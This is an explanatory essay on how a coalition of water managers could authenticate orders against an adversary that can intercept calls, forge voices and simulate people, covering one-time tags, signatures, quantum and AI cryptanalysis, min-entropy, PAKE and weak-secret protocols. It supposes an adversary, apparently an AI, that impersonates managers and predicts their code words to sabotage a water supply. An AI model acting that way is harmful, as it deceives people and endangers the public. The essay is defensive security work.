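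The pad provides perfect secrecy but doesn't authenticate the message. If the adversary guesses that Ruth is sending order 12, it can add 8 to the 70 and pass on 78. Daniel then subtracts 58 and reads order 20. The adversary has changed the order without learning the key. A coalition that wants both secrecy and authentication needs separate keys for the pad and the tag.

### Replays, delays and spoken code words

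A correct tag shows that Ruth sent the order, but not when she sent it. If Daniel crosses out each key after use, he will reject a recording of yesterday's call. But the adversary can answer Ruth's call in Daniel's voice and keep the order and its tag. Three days later, when stopping pump 4 will do the most harm, it calls Daniel in Ruth's voice and repeats them. He has never used that key, so he accepts the order.

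The managers therefore need freshness, or evidence that a message is recent. They could put the date into the message number. With a six-digit prime, the first three digits could give the day of the year and the last three the order number, so order 12 on 5 March would become 064012 in a non-leap year. They could instead give each line of the key sheet an expiry date. Both methods depend on a calendar that the adversary can't change, which rules out the clock on a networked phone.

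Daniel can also use challenge and response. He draws a random number, the challenge, and asks Ruth to include it in the message she tags, so a message tagged three days ago will contain the wrong number. The challenge must be long. If it has only three digits, the adversary can call Ruth, pretending to be Daniel, and give her a challenge of its own, which has a one in a thousand chance of matching the one Daniel later draws.

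Earlier checks failed when the adversary relayed a question to the real colleague and repeated the answer. Here, Ruth's answer is a tag that depends on her order, so an adversary that relays Daniel's challenge to her and her tag back to him only delivers the order she wanted to send. The tag doesn't protect anything the voice says afterward, so if the voice then tells Daniel to open the main valve too, he needs another tag.

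A spoken code word has none of these properties. If Ruth says "harvest" to prove who she is, the word isn't tied to any particular order. The adversary can cut the line as she says it, then call Daniel with its own order and the same word. Once Ruth has said the word, it is no longer safe to use, whether or not Daniel heard it.

Maurer notes that an adversary who controls the channel can always block messages, so a protocol can aim only to detect tampering. It also can't guarantee that both sides will notice a problem, because the adversary may delete the last message. If Daniel sends a tagged acknowledgement, he won't know whether Ruth received it. The managers therefore have to decide in advance how to interpret a missing reply.

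### What signatures and keyed hashes assume

One-time tags require many keys, because Ruth needs a separate stock for each of nineteen colleagues. Daniel also can't use her tag to prove to a third manager that the order came from her, because he holds the same key and could have made the tag himself.

Digital signatures solve both problems. Ruth keeps one private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check her signature but which should not help anyone forge it. Twenty managers then need twenty public keys instead of secrets for 190 pairs. A hidden microphone in the room where they exchange keys would make one-time keys worthless but would not compromise public keys, which have to be accurate but not secret.

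But if anyone can check a signature, so can the adversary. It can generate possible signatures and test them in private, where nobody can limit the number of attempts, until one passes. With unlimited computing power, this offline guessing always succeeds eventually. Maurer proves the corresponding result for public-key encryption, which can be secure only against adversaries with limited computing power. Signatures offer only computational security, which holds as long as some mathematical problem takes too long to solve.

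No method can authenticate a message without some earlier secret or authentic message. In Maurer's proof, two people start with no shared information that an eavesdropper lacks. The eavesdropper can then follow the same steps as the genuine sender, and the recipient will accept her messages just as often.

A hash function scrambles an input of any length into a short value, and a keyed hash mixes in a secret key so that the result can serve as a tag. Two managers can use one key for an enormous number of messages, but they have to assume that nobody can predict the tag for a new message from the tags of old ones. An adversary with unlimited computing power could do so by trying every key on a recorded message to see which one gives the recorded tag. For a 128-bit key, this takes up to 2¹²⁸ trials. A machine making a billion billion trials a second would need about ten trillion years, but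 a mathematical shortcut could let an adversary forge tags without trying every key.

### Quantum computers and hash-based signatures

For the most widely used signatures, such a shortcut already exists in theory. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1994, Peter Shor found a fast way to do this on a quantum computer. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* explains that his method works by finding a hidden periodicity. The same approach breaks signatures based on elliptic curves. Nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer large enough to break real keys, but governments are already preparing. US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

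Quantum computers weaken keyed hashes much less. The best general quantum search takes roughly the square root of the number of trials a classical search needs, so 2¹²⁸ becomes 2⁶⁴, and doubling the key length restores the margin. Quantum computers don't weaken one-time tags at all, because they can't distinguish between 101 equally likely keys either.

Several of the replacements for RSA, including the American standard ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Others rely only on hash functions. Leslie Lamport described the simplest of these in 1979. Before signing a single yes or no, Ruth draws two long random numbers and publishes the hash of each. She then reveals the first number for "yes" or the second for "no", and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published value. To turn her "yes" into a "no", a forger would have to find an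 input that hashes to the second published value. Longer messages need one pair for every bit, and each pair can be used only once. Later designs tie many of these one-time keys to a single public value.

Cryptographers regard hash-based signatures as the most cautious kind because their security depends on little beyond a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and infeasible to reverse. Every secure signature scheme needs such a function, but RSA and ML-DSA each also depend on a particular structured problem being hard. Hash-based signatures are long, however. The shortest in the American standard, SLH-DSA, has 7,856 bytes, or almost 19,000 digits. Reading one out over the telephone at two digits a second would take more than two and a half hours, so the managers would need computers to handle the signatures and would have to trust those computers.

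### What AI had achieved in cryptanalysis by late 2026

AI systems have found weaknesses both in cryptographic software and in the underlying mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) distinguishes programmers' mistakes, which a software update can correct, from mathematical flaws, which affect every correct implementation of an algorithm. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had already found programming mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. In July 2026, the company reported two mathematical flaws.

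One result concerned HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. In about 60 hours, and at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found a symmetry in the lattice that speeds up the search for the private key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but the designers withdrew the scheme, as *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) recounts. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack extends well-known tools and that AI is particularly suited to applying them thoroughly.

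The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher, which scrambles its input in ten rounds when the key has 128 bits. The model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, so it doesn't threaten even the weakened version. A third attack, more practical but preliminary, recovers the key of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer, but only when LEA runs 13 of its 24 rounds.

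On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, after a weekend of rumours that an AI had broken RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the rumours were false. An internal version of Claude had found a quantum attack on structured lattices, which ML-DSA uses because their extra regularity makes calculations faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that as one measure of the lattice grows, the cost of the attack rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. At the sizes in use, however, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the known attacks need.

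ML-DSA also gains strength by adding components of a fixed size, while the speed-up applies only to enlarging each component. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to introduce a mistake. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach practical sizes. Anthropic called the result a limited signal that structured lattices might have further weaknesses, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, told The Block's readers that the result vindicated plans to rely on hash-based signatures alone.

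By early December 2026, no AI was publicly known to have broken the mathematics of a cipher or signature in wide use. This is less reassuring about attacks an adversary might find than about attacks researchers might find. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. According to Martin, a computer has checked the proofs for the lattice papers, but only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers. Cryptography Engineering describes this checking as the bottleneck on progress. When an attack is practical enough to run, an adversary can avoid that bottleneck by testing whether the forged signature passes, and it has no reason to publish the result.

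### Whether hard problems bind any intelligence

Some people think that no degree of intelligence will overcome a well-designed cipher. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues this from complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem needs by any method. For many problems, such as choosing the most valuable set of objects that a bag can carry, nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Results about such problems cover every possible program, so they would apply to a superhuman AI as much as to a laptop. On this view, cryptographers should design ciphers that attackers can break only by solving such problems, and then the attackers' cleverness won't matter.

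*10 quick takes about AGI* presents the opposite case. Complexity theory mostly concerns methods that must solve every instance of a problem, but a forger has to solve only one, which may contain a regularity that makes it easy. For example, in 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key system based on the knapsack problem, which in the worst case is as hard as any problem in NP. A few years later, Adi Shamir broke the system by exploiting a hidden structure in the instances it generated. HAWK's symmetry was a similar weakness.

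Lattice cryptographers can partly answer this by proving, for some lattice problems, that solving random instances is as hard as solving the worst ones. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a defender of the new standards who relies on such a proof but grants that it is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the problem grows without limit and may have little bearing on keys of the size people use. The November attack is impractical for the same reason, so defenders of lattices can't consistently dismiss it as asymptotic while relying on an asymptotic proof.

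A bigger problem is that nobody has proved even the worst cases to be hard. Pebblebed acknowledges that the central conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproven, though it says that all serious researchers believe it. Even a proof would not be enough, because factoring could still be easy. Widely held beliefs can also turn out to be false. CIRG says in a footnote that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow such problems must be to solve, and that others have used the refutation to attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers.

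The evidence for hardness is therefore mostly a record of failed attacks. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that only attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models would make people trust it more. The record is strongest for ciphers and hash functions. Cryptography Engineering describes them as deliberately messy, with little structure for an attacker to exploit, whereas public-key systems depend on a few neat mathematical objects that too few people have studied. It is reasonable to expect some of these designs to withstand even a very capable AI, and *10 quick takes* makes the same prediction in an author's comment. But the managers can't calculate how likely that is, and the adversary may have a better estimate than they do.

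For routine business, they could accept this risk and use a hash-based signature or a keyed hash. For an order that could cut off a city's water, they could also require a one-time tag, so that a forger would have to defeat both. A proof that P equals NP would not help anyone forge Ruth's tag, although according to Pebblebed it would break all existing practical cryptography.

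## Measuring how predictable a secret is to a given adversary

A one-time tag resists forgery because dice make every key equally likely. If Ruth makes up her numbers instead of rolling dice, or a camera records part of her key sheet, some keys become more likely than others, and she and Daniel need to know how much protection they have left.

How predictable a secret is depends on who is guessing. If Ruth's code word is her grandmother's street, it may have 12 bits of unpredictability for a stranger who has to consider 4,096 streets, 3 bits for an adversary that has read the family's letters and narrowed the choice to eight, and 0 bits for a cousin who remembers the street.

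### Min-entropy given what the adversary knows

Call the secret *W* and the adversary's side information *Z*. For each thing *z* that the adversary might have learned, its best guess is the value of *W* that is then most likely. Average the chance that this guess is right over all the possible *z*, and convert the result to bits:

*H*(*W* | *Z*) = −log₂ ( average over *z* of max over *w* of P(*W* = *w* | *Z* = *z*) )

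Conditional min-entropy measures how hard it is to guess a secret, *W*, from what the attacker has seen, *Z*. Dodis and Wichs (2009) use it in *Non-Malleable Extractors and Symmetric Key Cryptography from Weak Secrets* because one usually can't analyse a secret in isolation from what the attacker has seen. If it equals *k*, no way of guessing *W* from *Z* succeeds with a probability above 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The definition covers every way of guessing, including those that no real computer could ever finish, so it already allows for unlimited computing power.

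The averaging matters when a leak is possible but unlikely. Suppose Daniel draws a six-digit number with dice and writes it on a slip of paper, and there is a 1% chance that a camera recorded the slip. If it did, the adversary will guess the number correctly. If it didn't, the adversary has a one-in-a-million chance. The average is just over 1%, so the number has about 6.6 bits instead of 20. It still has all 20 if no camera recorded the slip, but Daniel can't tell whether one did.

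If the side information can take at most 2 to the power of λ different values, it lowers the min-entropy by at most λ bits, so the answer to one yes-or-no question can at most double the adversary's chance of guessing the secret. If Daniel reveals that his number is even, the chance rises from one in a million to one in 500,000. The bound is uninformative when the side information is years of Ruth's messages and recordings, which contain far more bits than any word she could choose.

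### Why average entropy misleads

The better-known measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy, which averages over all the values a secret might have. It can be high even for a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose Ruth tosses a coin. On heads she uses her daughter's birthday, and on tails she draws one of 2⁴⁰ strings uniformly at random. The birthday has probability 1/2 and contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits. Each string has probability 1/2⁴¹, and together they contribute 1/2 × 41 = 20.5 bits. The Shannon entropy is therefore 21 bits, the same as for a uniform draw from about two million values.

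If there is a 50% chance that a secret is its owner's birthday, an adversary that knows the birthday will guess it first and be right half the time, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. Shannon entropy, which averages over all possible values of the secret, is never smaller than min-entropy, so using it instead can make the secret seem harder to guess than it is.

Min-entropy measures the adversary's chance of success with its best single guess, but it also limits the chance of success with several. If a secret has *k* bits of min-entropy, *q* guesses succeed with a probability of at most *q* times 2 to the power of minus *k*. This limit is exact for a dice-drawn secret. In the coin example, it overstates the adversary's chances after the first guess, because an adversary that has tried the birthday and failed still has 2⁴⁰ strings to search. Those strings are little help to a coalition that would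 lose a city's water supply if the first guess were right.

The managers also have to count guesses across the whole coalition. If all twenty share one code word and each allows three attempts, the adversary has sixty guesses. The managers can stop it sooner only by warning one another, and the adversary controls the lines they would use.

### Online and offline guessing

A 40-bit secret can be ample or almost worthless, depending on how the adversary tests its guesses. If it can test 10¹² guesses a second on its own, it will try all 2⁴⁰ values in about 1.1 seconds. If it has to say each guess to Daniel, who hangs up for good after the third wrong one, its chance of guessing the secret is about 1 in 370 billion.

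A secret needs about 65 bits to withstand a year of guessing by a machine that tests 10¹² guesses a second. Each doubling of the speed removes one bit of this protection, and the managers don't know how fast the adversary is.

To guess offline, an attacker needs something to test the guesses against. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) describes a common case, a stolen password file. The server has scrambled each password with a random value called a salt. A thief can scramble every common password with the same salts and look for matches.

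A telephone call can also provide such a test. Suppose Ruth and Daniel replace their key sheets with one word from a list of 1,000, and use a public hash function to turn it into the *a* and *b* of their tag. The adversary records "order 12, tag 98", computes the tag for order 12 under each of the 1,000 words, and keeps the words that give 98. About ten remain. A second recorded order under the same word will usually leave only the right one. If Ruth and Daniel had drawn *a* and *b* with dice, 101 equally likely keys would have remained after the first recording.

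### How password-authenticated key exchange removes offline guessing

Cryptographers have found a way to use a short password without giving an eavesdropper anything to test guesses against. Bellovin and Merritt (1992), in *Encrypted Key Exchange*, start from the problem that people pick bad passwords. In the obvious protocol, Ruth's computer picks a random session key, encrypts it with the password and sends it. Daniel's computer recovers the session key and uses it to encrypt a reply that begins with a standard phrase. An eavesdropper can guess a password, use it to recover a session key, and check whether that key decrypts the reply into sensible text. A wrong guess produces gibberish, so the eavesdropper can try every word in a dictionary in private.

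Bellovin and Merritt's protocol removes this test by encrypting a random public key with the password:

1. Ruth's computer makes a new public key and the matching private key. It encrypts the public key with the password and sends the result.
2. Daniel's computer uses the password to recover the public key. It picks a random session key, encrypts it with the public key, encrypts the result again with the password, and sends it back.
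3. Ruth's computer removes the outer layer with the password and the inner layer with the private key. Both computers now hold the session key.
4. The computers exchange random challenges encrypted with the session key, which proves that each holds it and that nobody is replaying an old conversation.

An eavesdropper who decrypts the opening message with a wrong password gets a string that looks as much like a public key as the real one. To check whether it is real, he would have to search for a session key that fits the rest of the conversation, and there are far too many possible keys to try. An impostor can still guess a password and run the protocol with it, but each run tests only one guess, and a failure alerts the person at the other end. Because guessing is limited in this way, a 20-bit password is about as safe against a computer as against a human caller.

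Small defects can destroy this protection. In the RSA system, one of the numbers in a public key is always odd. If the computers encrypt that number without disguising it, half the wrong passwords will decrypt it to an even number, and an eavesdropper can rule them out. Each conversation uses a new public key and eliminates half of the remaining wrong passwords, so about twenty recordings reduce a million candidates to one. Bellovin and Merritt call this a partition attack and prevent it by randomly choosing whether to add 1 to the number before encrypting it. In a later talk, also called *Encrypted Key Exchange*, Bellovin (2006) reported that other researchers had broken every variant in the paper except the original, though cryptographers had since proved some newer schemes secure.

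Protocols of this kind are now called password-authenticated key exchange, or PAKE. OPAQUE, a modern design, is for people logging in to a server. Bourdrez, Krawczyk and colleagues (2025) specify it in *The OPAQUE Augmented Password-Authenticated Key Exchange (aPAKE) Protocol*, an informational document that they state is "not a standard". The server never sees the password, but a thief who steals its records can still guess offline. Bourdrez and colleagues call this inevitable with a single server and recommend making each guess take more computation. If this slows the adversary by a factor of a million, a 40-bit password lasts about 13 days instead of a second.

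Two managers who share a word are closer to the setting of CPace, a protocol designed for two parties who both know the password. Its specification, *CPace, a balanced composable PAKE* (Abdalla, Haase and Hesse, 2026), was still under review in June 2026.

### What happens if the hard problem is easy

CPace and OPAQUE both depend on a form of the Diffie-Hellman problem. Two computers start from the same number *g*. One picks a secret *x* and sends *g* to the power of *x*, and the other picks a secret *y* and sends *g* to the power of *y*. Both can then calculate *g* to the power of *xy*. They do this in a number system where, as far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer can't find *x*, *y* or the shared result from the messages. In CPace, the password determines *g*, so only people who use the same password get the same key. The security proof for OPAQUE also treats its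 hash function as if it were perfectly random.

A large quantum computer could solve the Diffie-Hellman problem, and so could an adversary with unlimited computing power. Vos, Jarecki and Wood (2026), in *Hybrid Post-Quantum Password Authenticated Key Exchange*, explain that this would make offline guessing possible again, even on conversations recorded years earlier. The two numbers that CPace sends reveal nothing about the password, however powerful the listener is. But the computers then confirm the shared key or use it to encrypt something. For each password in the dictionary, the listener can recompute *g* and the shared key, then check whether that key fits the recording.

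An attacker who recovers a password can impersonate its owner until she changes it, which is worse than breaking an ordinary encrypted call and reading one old conversation. Vos and colleagues therefore propose running CPace first and feeding its result into a lattice-based protocol, so that an attacker has to solve two different problems to recover the password. They also point out that recovering a password later is of little value if its owners use it only once. Ruth and Daniel could reduce the danger by using a new word for every call, but this won't help against an adversary that can find the word during the call.

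### Authenticating with a partly known secret

Against an adversary that can solve any mathematical problem, security must come entirely from the secret's unpredictability. A key chosen by rolling dice is as unpredictable as its length allows. Cryptographers call a secret weak if the adversary knows something about it, and they have proved theorems about what two people can still do with a weak secret.

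Suppose Ruth and Daniel share a sheet of 600 random digits, and an adversary's camera has recorded 400 of them, but Ruth and Daniel don't know which. The sheet is about 1,993 bits long, but its min-entropy for the adversary is only 664 bits. If they use single lines of the sheet as keys, they will eventually pick one that the adversary has seen.

They can't fix this by using a public formula to turn the whole sheet into a shorter key. Dodis and Wichs's talk slides, *Round-Optimal Authenticated Key Agreement from Weak Secrets* (2009), show why no single formula works for every weak secret. For any formula, at least half of all possible sheets give keys that begin with the same bit. An adversary whose side information is that the real sheet belongs to that half has learned only one bit about the sheet but knows the first bit of the key.

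Ruth also can't always solve the problem by sending a calculated tag. Suppose she sends Daniel one message, he sends nothing, and their *n*-bit secret has min-entropy *k*, where *k* is *n*/2 or less. Dodis and Wichs proved that no method can keep the forger's chance of success below even one in four, a weak standard, for every such secret. This is true even if she only wants to say yes or no and can use her own random numbers.

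The tags modulo 101 show how knowing half of a key can be enough to forge a tag. Suppose the adversary has learned that *b* is 58 and knows nothing about *a*. It lacks half of the key's 13.3 bits, but it can forge order 0, whose tag is *a* × 0 + 58 = 58. In *Unconditional Authenticity and Privacy from an Arbitrarily Weak Secret*, Renner and Wolf give this as the general difficulty with one-message methods: what the adversary knows about the key might be the correct tag for some message.

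In their proof, Dodis and Wichs count the secrets under which a message would be accepted. Suppose Ruth wants to send "yes" using a 40-bit secret with 20 bits of min-entropy, so that about a million of the trillion values are still possible. If some message for "yes" would be accepted under a million or more secrets, the real secret might be drawn only from that group, and the adversary could then send the message without having heard anything.

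Otherwise, every message for "yes" is valid under fewer than a million secrets. If the million candidate values are scattered at random among the trillion, then on average Ruth's message is valid under at most one candidate besides the right one, because a million times a million divided by a trillion is one. An adversary that has heard her "yes" therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of guessing the whole secret, from which it can calculate how she would say "no".

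One-message methods exist for *k* above *n*/2, but they need long messages. If the adversary were missing 1,200 of the sheet's 1,993 bits, Ruth would have to send at least 791 bits, or about 240 digits.

### How a conversation helps

The limit disappears if Daniel can reply. Renner and Wolf showed this in 2003 with a protocol that works even if the adversary knows almost the entire secret. Ruth and Daniel cut the sheet into blocks and use the blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial. A challenge is a random number, and the answer is the polynomial's value at that number, which depends on every block. If they cut the 600 digits into 15 blocks of 40, then by Renner and Wolf's bound, an adversary that knows 400 of the digits has at most about a one in 20 trillion chance of answering a random challenge correctly.

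Ruth spells out her message in ones and zeros by choosing which challenges to answer, instead of tagging it. For each bit, she sends Daniel a challenge, and he returns the answer with his own challenge. She answers his challenge to send a 1 and leaves it unanswered to send a 0. The adversary can turn a 1 into a 0 by blocking her answer, but it can't turn a 0 into a 1, because it would have to produce an answer she never gave.

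To catch the blocking, Ruth uses only messages with equal numbers of ones and zeros, so that a missing 1 makes the counts unequal. Any shorter beginning of the message must also contain fewer ones than zeros, so that the adversary can't cut the message off early and pass the beginning off as the whole. Dodis and Wichs estimate that the protocol would need hundreds of exchanges in practice.

Their own protocol needs two messages, the fewest possible. Daniel sends a random number called a seed. He and Ruth each put the seed and the secret through a randomness extractor, a formula that produces a shorter key which looks random even to someone who knows the seed. Ruth then tags her order with this key and sends the order and the tag. Daniel draws the seed after the adversary has learned whatever it knows, so that knowledge can't depend on the seed. A fixed formula without a seed can fail, because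 the adversary's knowledge may happen to match the formula's weakness.

The adversary's best reply is to change the seed on its way to Ruth. She then makes a tag with the wrong key. If that key is related to Daniel's, her tag may help the adversary forge one that he accepts. In the version Dodis and Wichs know how to build, the extractor produces a series of blocks. An adversary who has changed the seed and seen the early blocks of Ruth's series still can't predict the later blocks of Daniel's.

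To send a 0, Ruth reads out blocks 1 and 4, and to send a 1 she reads out blocks 2 and 3. If the adversary hears her blocks 2 and 3, it still can't predict Daniel's block 4, which it needs to forge a 0. If it hears her blocks 1 and 4, block 1 doesn't help it predict Daniel's blocks 2 and 3, and block 4 is too short to reveal both of them. Dodis and Wichs extend this to longer messages by using four blocks for each bit.

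### What the weak-secret theorems require

Daniel needs a private source of random numbers that the adversary can't predict. The numbers don't have to be shared in advance, so a few dice in his drawer are enough. Dodis and Wichs note that without such a source most cryptographic tasks are impossible, even when the adversary is missing more than half of the secret.

Ruth and Daniel need a trustworthy lower limit on *k*, but they don't need to know which digits the adversary has seen or whether it knows something else, such as the sum of two lines. If the digits came from dice, they can get this limit by estimating how much of the sheet a camera could have caught. If Ruth made up the digits, nobody can give such a limit without knowing how well the adversary predicts her.

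"Arbitrarily weak" refers to the fraction of the secret the adversary is missing, but *k* itself must still be large. An adversary can always guess the whole secret with probability 2 to the power of minus *k* and then do everything Ruth can. If her secret is one of fifty equally likely lakes, no protocol can reduce a forger's chance below one in fifty. Dodis and Wichs's practical construction needs *k* to grow with the square of the desired security level, so it would be useless for a single code word.

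Therefore, only PAKE helps when the secret is a guessable word. It limits the adversary to one guess per attempt, but it fails if the mathematical problem it relies on is easy. The weak-secret protocols withstand unlimited computing power but need a long secret that retains plenty of unpredictability. Both need more arithmetic than a manager can do by hand, so the managers would have to trust a computer or calculator with the secret.

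### What it costs to reuse a weak secret

PAKE can produce any number of session keys from one password, but Dodis and Wichs's protocol can turn a weak secret into a strong key only once. The new key is somewhat shorter than *k* bits, and Ruth and Daniel use it up like any other supply of one-time keys. An order with a six-digit tag uses about 40 bits, so the 664 unknown bits on their sheet could protect at most sixteen orders, and fewer once the conversion loses some of those bits.

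If they keep answering challenges from the same sheet, each answer reveals more about it. Each answer in the polynomial example has 40 digits, and the adversary is missing only 200, so after five answers there is no mathematical guarantee left. Renner and Wolf warn that, instead of waiting for real calls, the adversary can pose as Ruth, send Daniel challenges of its own choosing and collect his answers until it has the entire key. They prevent this by limiting how many answers Daniel will ever give.

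In *Secure Authentication from a Weak Key, Without Leaking Information*, Bouman and Fehr found that Daniel can leak information just by accepting or rejecting a message. The adversary changes one bit of a seed and watches whether he accepts. If he still does, the change didn't affect his calculation, which may reveal a bit of the secret. Bouman and Fehr prevent this leak with a four-message protocol that lets two people keep a long-term key, but each use needs a new session key containing fresh randomness from outside.

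### An AI that simulates a member perfectly

The definition of conditional min-entropy allows any side information, including a perfect simulation of Ruth, with all her memories and her mood this morning, up to the moment she chooses a secret.

If she thinks of a word, the simulated Ruth thinks of the same one. If she rejects the obvious word and then rejects its replacement because an AI would expect that too, the simulation does the same and arrives at the same word. The word's min-entropy is near zero, though perhaps not exactly zero, because random noise in her nerves might tip a close decision. In that case, even a perfect simulation could give only the probability of each word.

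Now Ruth rolls five dice and looks up the result in a public list of 7,776 words. The adversary can simulate 7,776 copies of her, one for each result, and know exactly what each would do next, but it can't tell which copy matches the real Ruth because it doesn't know how her dice fell. Its best guess succeeds one time in 7,776, so the word has 12.9 bits against this adversary, the same as against a stranger.

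The argument assumes that the simulation covers Ruth but not the dice. An adversary with exact measurements of her hand, the dice and the table might calculate the roll, but this adversary can't sense the room. Ruth must also accept whatever comes up. If she rolls three words and keeps the one she likes best, the adversary can guess her favourite word on the whole list. The chance that this word came up is about 3 in 7,776, so letting her choose makes the secret 1.6 bits less unpredictable.

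### Whether errors in the model count as security

No real model of a person is perfect, and errors in the adversary's model of Ruth protect her. If the adversary's first guess is right only one time in thirty, her word has about 5 bits against that guess. A coalition might reasonably ask why it should ignore this protection.

The adversary may guess wrong because it lacks a fact, such as when Ruth took her word from a conversation that no device recorded. Under conditional min-entropy, this is real unpredictability, since nobody could do better with the same information. The adversary may also have all the relevant facts but draw poor conclusions from them. This doesn't count as unpredictability, because a better model working from the same data would guess the word. The managers can't tell from outside which of these happened.

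They also can't measure the protection by experiment. They could ask the best AI available to them to guess Ruth's word. If it succeeds one time in thirty, the word has at most about 5 bits of min-entropy. If it fails a thousand times, they have learned something about that AI but very little about a better one. Min-entropy depends on the best possible guesser, so tests with weaker guessers can only show that a secret is bad.

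Cryptographers trust a cipher after many people have publicly tried hard for years to break it and failed. Hardly anyone has tried to predict Ruth, so failed attempts to guess her word are weaker evidence that it is safe. The adversary's model of her will also improve as it collects more data, and nobody will announce that her word has become easier to guess.

The managers can still benefit from model error without relying on it. If Ruth likes her own word, she can combine it with a random one and require both. The pair is at least as hard to guess as the random word alone, however well the adversary knows her. The random part should be long enough to be safe by itself.

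## Code words, passwords and numbers that people make up

People usually make up a code word themselves and don't add a randomly chosen one, so the protection it gives depends on how predictable people are when they invent things. Nobody seems to have collected family code words at scale, so the evidence comes from guessing games, strings of digits that people tried to make random, and passwords.

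### Machines that beat people at guessing games

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine at Bell Laboratories that played matching pennies against their colleagues. In each round, the player and the machine secretly choose heads or tails. The machine wins if the choices match, and the player wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds in the long run, however clever the opponent.

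Hagelbarger described his matching pennies machine in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* in 1956. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt it and Shannon's machine in software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. SEER tracked three facts: whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last round. For each of the eight possible situations, it had a counter that went up when repeating its choice would have won and down when changing would have won. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so old history soon lost its influence. If SEER had won the last two times it was in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both times, it chose at random. SEER won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against people.

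Shannon's machine needed about half as many relays and tracked the player's wins and changes instead of its own. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes his 1953 memo, which lists the eight situations. Suppose Daniel has twice lost, switched and lost again, and both times he then switched once more. The next time he loses, switches and loses, the machine bets that he will switch again. If he did different things the last two times, the machine chooses at random.

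Shannon's machine needs only two bits of memory for each situation, or 16 in all. It "beat all comers", according to a South China Morning Post review of William Poundstone's book on prediction. When the engineers connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues got a similar result and then beat both machines with a program that looked for longer patterns.

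A player who knew Shannon's rules could track the 16 bits and do the opposite of whatever the machine was about to predict. The twenty managers are in the machine's position, because the adversary can simulate them and they can't simulate it.

### Digits and coin tosses that people invent

In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences* (2012), Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues asked twenty students to each produce two series of 300 digits from 1 to 9, as randomly as they could, at one digit per second. A program learned each student's favourite patterns from one series, allowing for small variations such as an inserted digit or two swapped digits, and then predicted the other series. Given the previous seven digits, it predicted the next one correctly 27% of the time on average, compared with 11% by chance. Its accuracy for individual students ranged from 14% to 46%.

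If every digit of a made-up six-digit number were as predictable as the average, the adversary would guess the whole number about one time in 2,600. For the most predictable student, it would succeed about one time in 106. If the number were randomly generated from the same nine digits, the chance would be one in 531,441. These estimates are rough. They may overstate the adversary's chances, because somebody guessing a new number doesn't have the seven digits before it, or understate them, because the program was very simple and had only 300 digits to learn from.

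Binary choices are predictable too. In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to type strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, "as random as possible". They also collected more than a hundred records of people playing against a prediction program. Their models predicted the next bit correctly about 64% of the time. Players who saw their running gains and losses in dollars were no more random than people who simply typed a string. But a few people were so close to random that none of the models predicted their next bit better than chance.

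When people try to make up random digits, they deviate from randomness in surprisingly individual ways. *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021) compared series of 300 digits from 115 people. Given one pair of series by the same person and one pair by different people, its method would rate the same-person pair as more similar about 96% of the time. The method worked almost as well on series produced a week apart, although only twenty people took that test.

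The researchers found no sign that people favoured or avoided their own birth dates, telephone numbers or postcodes, and concluded that each person has an individual way of generating digits. So even if Ruth keeps every date in her life out of her number, the adversary could predict it if it has seen enough other numbers she made up, such as old door codes and PINs.

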